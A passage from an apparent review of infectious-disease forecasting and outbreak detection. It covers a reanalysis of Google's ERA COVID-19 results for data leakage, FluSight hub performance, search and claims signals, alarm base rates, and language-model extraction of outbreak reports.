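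Part of the result still holds. Searches were significantly related to all three diseases, and the best networks followed the chickenpox trend much more closely than the regression did. These findings justify a proper test, but they are not enough to expect errors a quarter lower at an agency that already has last week's count.

### The COVID-19 result and its reanalysis

The second case passes most of the checks that the Korean study fails. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Aygün and colleagues tested ERA, Google's program-writing system, on US COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. They forecast the current week and the next three for 52 states and territories, and tested each program only on dates later than those used to choose it. The forecasts' average WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the US hub ensemble's 29.1.

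The weak point in the comparison is that Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the entire season, while the teams behind the ensemble had submitted their forecasts live, using the data available at the time. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged in their methods section that their approach ignored differences from the data available on each forecast date.

Suppose a state had 90 admissions one week and 100 the next, but hospitals had reported only 60 of the 100 when the forecasts were due. The hub's teams would have seen a fall from 90 to 60 and had to guess how much of it was real, while ERA's program would have used the full counts, which rose from 90 to 100.

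In the blog post *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a developer of COVID-19 forecasts called the result intriguing but warned that many models that looked strong on past data had failed in real time, partly because reports arrived late or were later corrected.

In August 2026, Bracher and Funk measured the effect using materials shared by Aygün and colleagues. They grouped 1,430 state-week combinations by how much the latest count available to the ensemble later changed, and calculated ERA's relative WIS for each group.

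| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA scored 31% better than the ensemble where the data were revised by more than a quarter, but had no advantage where they barely changed. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, fewer than 1% of the total, account for 20% of the overall difference. In those nine, the average WIS was 88 for ERA and 189 for the ensemble. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024, during the holiday reporting disruption, account for 28% of the overall difference.

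Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The pattern is hard to explain otherwise, but the groups in the middle of the table leave a little doubt. ERA was 5% to 8% better where the latest count changed by only 1% to 10%, and its overall advantage would still have been 7% without the most heavily revised group. Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and a better model could gain more in them. Rerunning ERA on the archived first reports would show how much of the improvement was real.

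The paper's other headline result is even weaker. Aygün and colleagues tried more than 30 forecasting strategies and report that 14, most of them hybrids, beat the ensemble. But they used only three forecast dates in April 2025, again scoring the forecasts with data from 1 May, so some strategies would be expected to beat the ensemble by chance.

Bracher and Funk promised to link any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but their manuscript links none. They still consider matching the hub's ensemble with automatically written programs an achievement in itself. They recommend testing new models by submitting forecasts to a hub before the outcome is known, which rules out this kind of leakage. Martinson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ERA, tested a revised version this way in 2025–26.

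## How the models have performed in live forecasting

Live forecasts are the strongest evidence about a model because they are submitted before the outcome is known, so forecasters can't use late reports or choose the best of many versions after seeing the results. However, they cover fewer seasons than tests on past data. They show that models built with machine learning, which includes neural networks, can forecast about as well as the best alternatives. It is much less clear that search, social media or weather data improve live forecasts, because ranking whole models doesn't show what each input contributed.

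### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub specifies what to forecast, for which places, how many weeks ahead and in what file format. Each week the health agency publishes new counts, and teams submit their forecasts by a deadline. Teams in the US COVID-19 hub have one day to do this, according to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025). The hub keeps the dated files, combines the forecasts into an ensemble, and scores the forecasts once the official counts are available.

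CDC's influenza hub, FluSight, has run since the 2013–14 season. It builds its ensemble by taking the median of the submitted values at each probability level. If five models put the upper end of their 95% intervals at 24,000, 25,000, 27,000, 38,000 and 45,000 admissions, the ensemble's upper end is 27,000. This keeps one extreme forecast from distorting the ensemble, but it also means the ensemble's interval can miss a surge that two of the five models correctly allowed for.

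Teams sometimes skip weeks, which can distort a simple average of their scores. In 2022–23, the team behind the diffusion model Influpaint submitted only 76% of the possible forecasts. The model's average WIS was 61, better than the baseline's 68, but its relative WIS, which compares models on the forecasts they have in common, was 1.05, or 5% worse than the baseline.

Teams also change their models during a season. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, calls its own entry "a moving target" in its *season summary 2025*. The group changed the entry several times and could weight its component models differently in each state. A live score therefore reflects a team's work over a winter, and an agency that runs the published program without the team may get different results.

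### Ten seasons of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers six seasons of forecasts of influenza-like illness (ILI), from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and four of hospital admissions, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. In the ILI seasons, statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and mechanistic models (which simulate how an infection spreads). In the admissions seasons, no type was consistently better. The statistical models may have lost their advantage because the change of target left them with only a short record to fit.

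Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice probably helps, but teams with poor results may also be more likely to drop out.

Individual models' performance varied considerably in the first two seasons of admissions forecasts. The table gives selected results from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024). A relative WIS below 1 is better than the baseline, and values in the last column should be close to 95%.

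| Model | Type | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 | Outcomes inside 95% intervals, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | Mechanistic | 1.02 | 0.61 | 78% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.74 | 0.67 | 87% |
| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | 0.83 | 0.70 | 80% |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Ensemble with machine learning | – | 0.73 | 82% |
| FluSight ensemble | Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 | 81% |
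| VTSanghani-ExogModel | Machine learning | – | 0.98 | 61% |
| Baseline | Statistical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 74% |
| Influpaint | Statistical | – | 1.05 | 75% |

The best model of 2022–23 had performed slightly worse than the baseline the season before, so an agency that adopts the previous season's best model takes a considerable risk. Only CMU-TimeSeries, Delphi's entry, beat the ensemble in both seasons. The one model classed purely as machine learning barely improved on the baseline, and its prediction intervals were far too narrow.

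The labels do not reliably identify which models are neural networks. Mathis and colleagues list Influpaint as statistical, although a neural network produces its forecasts. Influpaint's record also shows how much one season can mislead. When Lemaitre and Lessler ran it on final data for 2023–24, it ranked 5th of 33 models, ahead of the ensemble, which ranked 8th. Because the season was different and the program may have improved, it is impossible to tell how much the final data helped.

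The ensemble's main advantage is that it rarely does badly anywhere. It matched or beat the baseline in 47 of 52 states and territories in 2021–22, more than any submitted model, and in all 52 the following season. The ten-year review places it among the top forecasts every year, but Lemaitre and Lessler ranked it only 20th of 43 for 2024–25. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Lemaitre and Lessler added up the WIS in admissions, which gives most weight to large states and peak weeks, while the review used a relative score on a logarithmic scale.

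### The 2025–26 season and Google's first place

In 2025–26, 34 teams submitted 53 models to FluSight. CDC assessed the 39 that had supplied at least 75% of the requested forecasts. The ensemble came seventh overall and was one of 12 models that beat the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction. Nobody could have been sure in November which six models would do better than the ensemble.

Google's entry ranked first in CDC's evaluation of flu hospitalization forecasts. Shamsi announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026) on the day CDC published the evaluation. The entry combined several programs written by ERA, Google's program-writing system. Combining them was sensible, because nine of ERA's programs had scored worse than the hub's baseline in an earlier retrospective test on COVID-19 admissions by Aygün and colleagues. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions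 as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model as a contributor, so the ensemble it beat included its own forecasts.

Google submitted influenza forecasts for every state each week, up to four weeks ahead, so this result, unlike the disputed COVID-19 one, did not rely on final data. It is strong evidence that a language model can write competitive influenza forecasting programs, although it covers only one winter.

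Google also took part in the hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that its forecasts had the best average accuracy for all three viruses. They set the score of CDC's ensemble at 1, so Google's relative WIS was below 1 each time. CDC's evaluation sets the baseline at 1, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Martinson and colleagues more cautiously describe Google's forecasts as consistently matching or outperforming the ensembles.

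| Virus | Google's live result, 2025–26 | Who did the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1st of 39 models; ensemble 7th | CDC |
| COVID-19 | Relative WIS below 1; best average score | Public leaderboard run by a consultant to the project |
| RSV | Relative WIS below 1; best average score | Google's own analysis |

The COVID-19 and RSV results are less certain than the influenza result. Google Research (2026) explains in *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* that Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician and consultant on the project, runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Reich is also one of Martinson's co-authors. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google relied on internal analysis. Google joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs only in late 2025. First place for RSV may mean beating only a few competitors, since four groups contributed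 admissions forecasts in one week shown on CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*. Even so, matching the RSV ensemble is notable, because hospitals had been required to report RSV for only one previous winter.

Neither of Google's two accounts lists the inputs to its disease forecasts. Dorfman and Brenner mention Google Trends, but for a separate project on retail sales. They do not attribute the disease forecasts' accuracy to search, social media or weather data, or compare forecasts made with and without them. Google's first-place finish is therefore not evidence that such data improve disease forecasts.

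It is also not straightforward evidence for neural networks. The language model that writes the programs is a neural network, but the programs can use any method, and Martinson and colleagues describe them as methodologically diverse.

### Turning points

US influenza admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% and 95% prediction intervals did not capture either the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January. A hospital planning for the top of the 95% range would have been short of beds around Christmas.

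The ensemble's 95% intervals had also failed three years earlier, when admissions rose steeply through October and November 2022. In the worst week for forecasts one week ahead, they contained the outcome in about 15 of 52 states and territories (29%). In the worst week for forecasts four weeks ahead, they did so in about eight (15%). The averages for the whole season were 86% at one week and 78% at four, so an agency that saw only those averages would not have known how badly the intervals failed during the surge.

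German forecasters also struggled with the peak in 2024–25. Most models in the live system evaluated by Schienle beat simple benchmarks, and their prediction intervals were well calibrated overall. When the evaluation included separate forecasts for age groups, most differences from a persistence baseline were statistically significant. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. Some forecasts showed SARI admissions starting to fall in late January, but they didn't fall until mid-February, so hospitals relying on those forecasts would have expected relief two or three weeks too soon. The German ensemble was among the best performers but, unlike ensembles in earlier related projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

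A flat central forecast can be reasonable when the date of the peak is uncertain. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to peak in week 2, 3 or 4. In each case, there are 1,000 admissions in the peak week, 600 in the weeks on either side and 300 two weeks away.

| | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Middle peak | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Late peak | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
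| Median forecast | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The median stays at 600, although every possible epidemic reaches 1,000. A good forecaster would give an interval from 300 to 1,000, so the flat median wouldn't mislead anyone who looks at the whole range. This doesn't excuse the US forecasts of late December, because the outcome fell outside their range.

COVID-19 case forecasts had a similar weakness. McDonald and colleagues found that central forecasts tended to be too low while cases were rising and too high while cases were falling, which they call typical of all forecasters. In their own forecast for the New York City area on 15 October 2020, the 50% interval included the coming rise, but the median was clearly below it. All their models generally did worse during surges. Outside signals are often added to give earlier warning of a surge, so surges are the hardest test of their value.

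### What outside signals added to COVID-19 forecasts

McDonald and colleagues tested what each signal contributed. The test was retrospective, but they trained each model on the case counts available on the forecast date, including figures that the authorities later corrected. They made daily forecasts from 9 June to 31 December 2020 for 306 US hospital regions, each a group of counties served by the same hospitals.

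They used a simple autoregression and added one signal at a time:

forecast for day t + a = α + [β₀·Y(t) + β₁·Y(t−7) + β₂·Y(t−14)] + [γ₀·X(t) + γ₁·X(t−7) + γ₂·X(t−14)]

Here Y is the number of daily cases per 100,000 people, averaged over a week, X is the outside signal, and a is between 7 and 21 days. The comparison model omits the second bracket. The researchers fitted the formula separately for the median and six other quantiles, which gave three prediction intervals. Every day they re-estimated the formula's seven parameters using the latest 21 days from all 306 regions, a large training set of 6,426 examples.

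Three of the five signals came from medical insurance claims. The fourth was a Facebook-based survey that asked people whether they knew someone ill in their community. The fifth was the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

| Signal | Effect over the whole period | Effect while cases were rising |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for confirmed COVID-19 | Among the largest gains at short range | No average gain |
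| Claims for COVID-like symptoms, first source | Almost none | Often harmful |
| Claims for COVID-like symptoms, second source | Among the largest gains at short range | Often harmful |
| Survey on illness in the community | Moderate, and largest at long range | No average gain |
| Google searches on smell and taste | Moderate | Average gain |

At best, the models' weighted interval score (WIS), a measure of forecast error, was about 20% lower than the persistence baseline's. For forecasts three weeks ahead, it was about 10% lower. Part of this improvement came from past case data, so the outside signals accounted for only some of it. McDonald and colleagues call the gains clear but modest and say that none of the signals was transformative.

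The signals carried useful information, because the improvement essentially disappeared when the researchers replaced each signal with random values drawn from its own history. But most of the benefit came when cases were level or falling. The signals tended to lead cases more clearly in declines than in surges, which may explain why they helped so little when cases were rising.

During surges, only the Google searches improved forecasts on average, and they had an advantage in the test. McDonald and colleagues used the search data with no delay, whereas in 2020 Google published them at least a week late. A forecast made on 1 November for 8 November could therefore use searches up to 1 November, although Google would not have released those figures until about 8 November. McDonald and colleagues argue, correctly, that the delay was not inherent in search data, but a health agency at the time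 would still have had to wait. However, Google's privacy rules left search data for an average of only 105 of the 306 regions. The researchers filled the gaps with zeros, and fuller data might have improved the forecasts more.

The benefit of adding signals also depended on the size of the region, and was generally less clear for whole states. McDonald and colleagues suggest that case counts for smaller regions are noisier, so a second measurement helps to average out the noise. The simple autoregression already does well with the steadier state counts. A city or county health department may therefore gain more from an outside signal than a national agency would, provided the signal isn't too noisy at that scale.

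Using final data instead of the data available on the forecast date made the forecasts look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the signals. The first source of insurance claims for COVID-like symptoms was as useful as the best signals on final data, but it added almost nothing when the forecasts used only the claims that had arrived by the forecast date, because clinics and insurers were still processing many others.

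Official COVID-19 case counts reached the researchers after only one day, faster than the claims or the survey. The signals could therefore help only by helping to predict future cases or by reducing noise. In the influenza study by Morris and colleagues, official rates arrived two weeks late, and a neural network that used search data consistently beat the same network without it. The findings are compatible because official reporting was much slower in the influenza study.

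McDonald and colleagues tested only linear formulas and one signal at a time, though they doubted that a more sophisticated method would change their main conclusion. A neural network could combine several signals or give searches more weight at the start of a wave. The study's data also cover only seven months of 2020, before most people had any immunity to COVID-19.

### Newer comparisons and live systems

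Delphi has since designed tests with added inputs for influenza and COVID-19, including emergency-department visits, wastewater measurements and Google searches for symptoms. For influenza, the group simulated a delay of about seven days in the emergency-department data. It used the latest available search values without a delay, as a best case, although search data have in the past suddenly disappeared and then arrived late. Any gain from searches under those conditions is therefore an upper limit on what an agency could expect in live use. Tests on past data could also overstate the value of the wastewater measurements, because their processing uses some later information.

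Some live systems already use data other than past cases or admissions. According to *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, some of Delphi's submissions to the COVID-19 hub drew on surveys and insurance claims. One Health Trust's *Respiratory Illness Forecasts* come from neural networks that combine past admissions with other predictor variables. If such a system scored well, that would not show whether the additional data helped.

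Social media data are especially hard to use within a forecasting hub's schedule. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM* notes that the data take time to process, while teams have only a day to submit. A late forecast can't contribute to that week's ensemble.

A hub could find out with fairly little effort whether an outside signal improves forecasts by accepting the same model twice, once with the signal and once without. FluSight already accepts several models from one team. Both versions would need the same training weeks and settings, and the team would have to make any mid-season change to both. With forecasts for about 50 jurisdictions every week, small differences would soon show, but it would take several winters to learn whether the signal helps in unusual winters. The team should also report results separately for weeks of rapid rise.

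## Detecting an outbreak before official reports show it

Forecasts are weakest when an epidemic changes direction. Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) note in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* that researchers who evaluated the US COVID-19 hub advised against using its forecasts to judge whether or when a trend would change quickly. An outbreak detector only has to identify whether a sustained rise is beginning, not predict how many cases will follow.

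An outbreak detector has fewer examples to learn from than a seasonal forecaster, which has an epidemic every winter and hundreds of weekly counts. The US counties that Stolerman and colleagues studied averaged fewer than five COVID-19 outbreaks each in two years. A new disease has no past counts to train a network on, and heavy news coverage distorts the searches for it. None of the three COVID-19 systems described below relies on a neural network to raise its warnings, which is sensible with so little data.

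### From an expected level to an alarm

A developer first estimates a signal's level without an outbreak, usually from earlier years, and then sets an alarm threshold above it. Suppose a county normally has 100 fever searches per million, with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation follows a bell curve, a threshold of 120 produces a false alarm in about 2.3% of quiet weeks, or roughly once a year. An agency that watches 97 such counties would get about 115 false alarms a year. A threshold of 130 would reduce that to about seven, but the agency would miss an outbreak that raised searches to 125.

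A threshold that ignores the time of year can flag an ordinary season as an outbreak. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model coordinates monitoring of more than 50 diseases. Where enough past data exist, the system issues at least its lowest warning when the latest count reaches the median of past counts, and its highest when the count reaches the 90th percentile. If a disease follows its past pattern, the system will issue some warning in at least half of all weeks and its highest in about one in ten. For influenza, most of the highest warnings would come in normal winter weeks.

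Wei and colleagues report forecasts about 10% better than those of the strongest competing system on Chinese data and 14% better on US data. These figures don't measure how often a warning is right. Where a disease has little or no case history, the language model judges the risk level itself, and forecast accuracy doesn't show how good that judgement is.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that set it off. For example, an alarm might have a sensitivity of 80% and also sound in 5% of quiet county-weeks (a county-week is one county observed for one week). If an outbreak starts in one of every 100 county-weeks, then 10,000 county-weeks include 100 outbreaks, and the alarm catches 80 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the 9,900 quiet county-weeks, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are real.

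Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 17%, because nearly all the alarms come from quiet weeks. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 24%. Waiting for a second signal, such as doctors' searches for drug doses, to cross its own threshold also reduces false alarms. The table assumes that both signals have the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate and detect real outbreaks independently.

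| Rule | Outbreaks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either of two independent signals | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both of two independent signals | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Both signals, which often react to the same news | 64 | 301 | 18% |

Requiring two independent signals makes an alarm far more trustworthy, although the agency now misses 36 outbreaks instead of 20. The last row covers the case where news stories set off both signals in 3% of quiet weeks and the remaining false alarms are independent. Each signal still has a 5% false-alarm rate, but requiring the second now makes an alarm only slightly more trustworthy. Searches for "fever" and tweets about fever are such a pair, because one alarming broadcast can raise both.

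Testing patients provides a better check because news coverage can't make a laboratory test positive. If a broadcast prompts healthy people to visit clinics, the share of positive tests falls. If clinics usually find the virus in two of every 100 patients with a cough and now find it in 15, the outbreak is probably real. For a new disease, though, someone must first develop a test and produce enough kits.

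### COVID-19 searches in early 2020

When COVID-19 reached Europe, no country had enough reliable counts to train a search model in the usual way. In *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021) instead used a survey of 381 British patients, which gave the share who had each of 19 symptoms. They grouped searches by symptom, added a twentieth group for terms such as "coronavirus", and scaled each group's frequency to between 0 and 1. Their daily score was a weighted average:

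score = (w₁·x₁ + … + w₂₀·x₂₀) ÷ (w₁ + … + w₂₀)

Here x is a group's search frequency and w is the share of patients with that group's symptom. The group for the disease itself has a weight of 1. Suppose there are only three groups: cough, with a weight of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.4; loss of smell, with a weight of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.9; and the disease name, with a weight of 1 and a frequency of 0.6. The score is (0.28 + 0.18 + 0.60) ÷ 1.9 = 0.56. The researchers used the average score over the previous eight years as the expected level, with a band of two standard deviations on either side.

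This weighting doesn't require case counts, but it measures how common a symptom is among patients, not how well the symptom distinguishes COVID-19 from a cold. When Lampos and colleagues later compared searches with confirmed cases in four English-speaking countries, rarer symptoms such as loss of smell were more informative than cough, fever or fatigue. That comparison required months of case counts, which an analyst doesn't have at the start of an epidemic.

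To reduce the effect of news, the researchers forecast each day's score in two ways. One forecast used the scores of the previous two days. The other also used the share of news articles that were about COVID-19. If the news data made the forecast more accurate, they reduced the score:

γ = error with news data ÷ error without news data

corrected score = γ × original score

If the errors are 0.04 and 0.05, γ is 0.8 and a score of 0.56 falls to 0.45. If the news data do not help, γ stays at 1. The researchers also smoothed γ over a week. On average the correction lowered the scores by 16.4% in the two weeks before and after their peaks, and by 3.3% at other times.

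The correction is only a rule of thumb. A 20% smaller forecast error does not mean that 20% of the searches came from healthy people. Because news coverage rose along with infections, the correction can remove searches by people who were ill. It can also remove too little, because the previous days' scores already include searches prompted by earlier news.

### What a 17-day lead means

The corrected scores preceded confirmed cases by an average of 16.7 days and deaths by 22.1 days. Lampos and colleagues calculated these leads afterwards by sliding the case curve back until it best matched the search curve. The lead over cases ranged from 6 days in Australia to 31 in Canada. They left South Africa out of the average because its lead of 53 days was an outlier, which they thought might reflect limited testing or unequal internet access.

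The result comes from matching whole curves, including the peak and decline, so it doesn't show that the method could have given an early warning. The researchers also smoothed the curves with averages that included three later days. An agency in early March would have had neither the rest of the curve nor those three days. The researchers didn't test how often the score would have crossed a threshold in a year without a new disease, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

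Part of the lead that searches had over confirmed COVID-19 cases came from slow testing. For the UK as a whole, searches best matched the confirmed cases reported 24 days later. English general practitioners also ran a swabbing scheme that included many people without COVID-19 symptoms, and searches led its results by a week or a little more.

Even so, Public Health England used the scores during the epidemic, including them in its weekly COVID-19 reports. The agency said they gave important information about community spread when only hospital patients could get a test, and it interpreted the later fall in searches as an early sign that distancing was working. However, this favourable assessment appears in a paper with a co-author from the agency, and officials already knew about the epidemic.

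### Transferring a model from Italy

A model trained in a country that an epidemic reached early can be applied to countries it reaches later. Lampos and colleagues trained regressions on Italian searches and confirmed cases, then applied them to seven other countries. Because the epidemics were at different stages, they first aligned each country's search data with Italy's by shifting it up to 45 days. They then matched each Italian query to the foreign-language query about the same symptom whose frequency over time was most similar. Finally, they rescaled the new queries to the Italian range and applied the Italian weights, averaging the results of about 85,000 versions of the regression.

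In five of the seven countries, all but Australia and South Africa, the transferred estimate peaked about two to three weeks before confirmed cases. It lagged the symptom-based score by about five days, but it should react less to news, because the regression had learned which searches accompanied actual cases in Italy. In England it also matched the swabbing results more closely than the news-corrected score did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.86.

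The transferred model shows the direction of an epidemic better than its size. Its weights reflect how Italy tested and counted patients, so its raw output is roughly what Italy would have reported rather than what Britain or Greece would. The method can't help the first country a disease reaches. It also assumes that people in both countries search in similar ways when they fall ill, which is hard to check before the second country has its own cases.

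### Warnings for US counties

By 2022 there had been enough COVID-19 outbreaks to count how many a method detected and how many it missed. Stolerman and colleagues studied 97 counties, most of them populous, from January 2020 to January 2022. They dated the start of an outbreak to the first week when there was at least a 95% probability that each infected person was infecting more than one other person on average, provided that this lasted at least two weeks. Of the 464 outbreaks they found, they used the first in each county only for training, which left 367 for testing.

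Their system could draw on Google searches, tweets, doctors' searches in a medical reference tool, requests for directions in Apple Maps, official cases and activity in neighbouring areas. For each county it chose the six data series that had best preceded earlier outbreaks there. It then counted how many of the six had begun to rise in the past three weeks and converted that number n into an index:

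M = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−n)) − 1

One rising series gives an index, M, of 0.46, two give 0.76 and three give 0.91. The program raises an alarm when M passes a threshold, which it resets after each outbreak to balance hits against misses and false alarms. For a county's second outbreak, the threshold is based on only one earlier outbreak.

The table compares this system with the best single search term and with a simple rule that gives a warning whenever cases rise from one week to the next. A warning counts as early if it comes one to six weeks before the outbreak.

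| Rule | Early | Same week | Up to 2 weeks late | No alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise in cases | 337 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 617 |
| Searches for "How long does covid last?" | 237 | 25 | 30 | 75 | 374 |
| Combined system | 254 | 30 | 26 | 57 | 110 |

The simple rule gave the most early warnings because it raised alarms so often, but 63% of its alarms were false. The combined system gave 83 fewer early warnings and 507 fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm for 57 outbreaks. Stolerman and colleagues count only 10 of these as missed and call the other 47 "soft warnings", because the index came close to the threshold without crossing it. An official who waited for the alarm would have had no warning of any of the 57. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but would also cause more false alarms.

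About 74% of the combined system's alarms were followed or accompanied by an outbreak, far more than the 14% in the base-rate example. The figure falls to 68% if 36 further alarms, which preceded only a mild rise in cases, count as false. Much of the difference arises because outbreaks were common. There were 464 in about 10,100 county-weeks, and an alarm counted as early if it came in the six weeks before one, so an alarm in a randomly chosen week would have had a better than one-in-four chance of counting as early. A much higher share of the system's alarms would be false for a disease that broke out once in ten years.

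The long window also makes some of the lead times doubtful. The most common lead time was six weeks, the longest allowed, which 62 alarms had. Stolerman and colleagues suggest that people may search when someone close to them is ill, weeks before they catch the infection themselves. That could explain some of these alarms, but others may have been unrelated to the outbreak that followed.

The six series were not independent either. For the first outbreak tested in each county, the system selected searches for "covid" in 95 of 97 counties, "covid-19" in 89 and "covid symptoms" in 74. One news story could easily increase searches for all three terms and raise the index to 0.91.

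The study replayed past data, and no agency received its warnings live, although the abstract describes tests "as events were unfolding". To imitate real conditions, the researchers delayed official case counts by seven days and search data by two. A fixed delay does not reproduce later corrections to the counts, so prediction may have been somewhat easier in the replay than in live use. Some of the inputs have since stopped or are no longer free. The medical reference tool stopped supplying data after March 2021, Apple's page no longer had current data by April 2022, and free access to Twitter ended in 2023.

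The system gave early warning of 66% of outbreaks before December 2021 and 87% of those afterwards, when the Omicron variant arrived. More training examples probably improved its performance, but Omicron also spread almost everywhere at once, which may have made its outbreaks easier to detect.

### Combining weak signals and similar regions

In November 2025, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) published a different approach in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*. Their method, LRTrend, doesn't reduce each signal to "rising" or "not rising". It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the recent values, and the slope is the daily growth rate. For a window of n days with random noise of standard deviation σ, the uncertainty of that slope is

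standard error = σ × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))

If cases grow by 5% a day, they double in two weeks. With 20% noise in daily counts, the standard error of the estimated daily growth rate is 3.8 percentage points for a 7-day window and 0.7 for a 21-day window. Flat but noisy data can therefore look like 5% growth by chance over one week, but almost never over three. The longer window is slower to detect an outbreak, because one that began a week ago fills only the last third of it.

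Lyu and colleagues applied the method to 12 daily data series from January 2021 to June 2022. The task was to detect 488 upswings in 152 US hospital regions, and they set the false-positive rate at 5%. The table shows results for single series with a window of about three weeks.

| Series | Upswings detected | Typical delay after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, confirmed cases, insurance claims for confirmed COVID-19 | 80–95% | Under 2 weeks |
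| Medium group, such as doctor visits and a survey on recent testing | 30–50% | Longer |
| Weak group, such as the share of positive antigen tests and self-reported symptoms | Under 20% | Over a month |

The delays for the weaker series look worse partly because the researchers counted each undetected upswing as a 60-day delay. Searches about fever and loss of smell or taste were in the medium group, and searches about breathing problems were in the weak group. The top three series had an advantage because the researchers also used them to decide when an upswing had occurred. When they used admissions alone to decide this, cases and claims still did well.

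These detections came after an upswing had begun, so they did not predict it, and official counts were among the best sources. For a disease that hospitals and laboratories already report daily, a better trend test on the official data may be the quickest improvement.

Outside signals help more when good counts are missing. Combining the weak series improved detection by an average of 50% over the best single one. The gain was 21% for the medium series and only 2% for the strongest. Lyu and colleagues also report 7% to 70% better detection than the method of Stolerman and colleagues on the same data, depending on the quality of the series. They ran that comparison themselves, using their own definition of an upswing.

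To combine k series, LRTrend converts each growth rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above normal, and calculates

combined z = (z₁ + … + z_k) ÷ √k

Four series that each have a z-score of 1.5 give a combined score of 6 ÷ 2 = 3. In a quiet period, a single series would reach 1.5 about 7% of the time, but if the series are independent, the combined score would reach 3 only about once in 740 times. If the same news story moved all four, they amount to one observation, and the true chance is still 7%. Lyu and colleagues set their alarm cutoffs from past data, which guards against this error in their own test. With a new disease, an agency would have no past data to set cutoffs from.

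LRTrend can also share information between regions. For each region, it finds the three regions with the most similar past growth rates and averages over them, which often improved detection by 10% to 20%. Only 10% to 30% of the matched regions were in the same state. Averaging over regions linked by distance, commuting or travel tended to worsen detection. The matches reflect how COVID-19 had spread, and a disease carried by mosquitoes or contaminated food could link quite different regions.

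The researchers reconstructed all these detections afterwards, as with the county warnings. They also warn that symptom searches can't separate COVID-19 from influenza. This matters less if an agency only wants to know whether respiratory illness is rising, but the agency can't tell from searches for fever that the cause is new.

### Language models and scattered outbreak reports

The first sign of an unfamiliar disease may appear in a local news report rather than in numerical data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has been testing whether language models can turn such text into usable data. Consoli, Markov and colleagues tested several models on outbreak reports from the World Health Organization (WHO) and ProMED, a service that collects reports from public sources, in *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (2024). *An Epidemiological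 Knowledge Graph* (2025) used several models to extract the disease, country, date, cases and deaths from WHO reports, with instructions not to invent missing values.

A program that extracts details from outbreak reports can process thousands of them in many languages. Given the invented report "14 people in the district have had an unexplained fever since 3 May and three have died", it can record the place, the date, 14 cases and three deaths, and leave the disease blank. The Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, published in July 2026, describes working prototypes, including one that combines related reports into an account of how an outbreak developed.

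The prototypes combine several language models to make the results more reliable. If three models each misread a figure in 10% of reports, independently of one another, a majority will be wrong in about 3%. The gain is smaller if the models misread the same ambiguous sentences, which may well happen. Agreement between the models also confirms only the content of a report, not its accuracy, so all three can correctly extract a false rumour that a newspaper printed.

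Duplicate reports can also inflate the count. If one report gives 14 cases in a district and a second gives 17, the second could be an update of the first or describe a separate cluster. A program that adds them gets 31. Someone may have to phone the district to find out whether the total is 17 or 31.

The Joint Research Centre lists invented information, opaque reasoning and slow updating of knowledge among the technical limits of language models. Slow updating is a problem for detecting outbreaks because a model trained before a disease was named may mistake its first cases for a familiar disease. Language models also can't find outbreaks that nobody has written about, and places with few journalists and clinics produce few reports.

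WHO's outbreak notices are official reports, so extracting data from them saves reading time but cannot give warning before the authorities know. Local news and ProMED have a better chance of providing early warning. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) describes the research as exploratory. It says AI combines scattered information faster than manual review, but this does not show that AI detects outbreaks before officials do.

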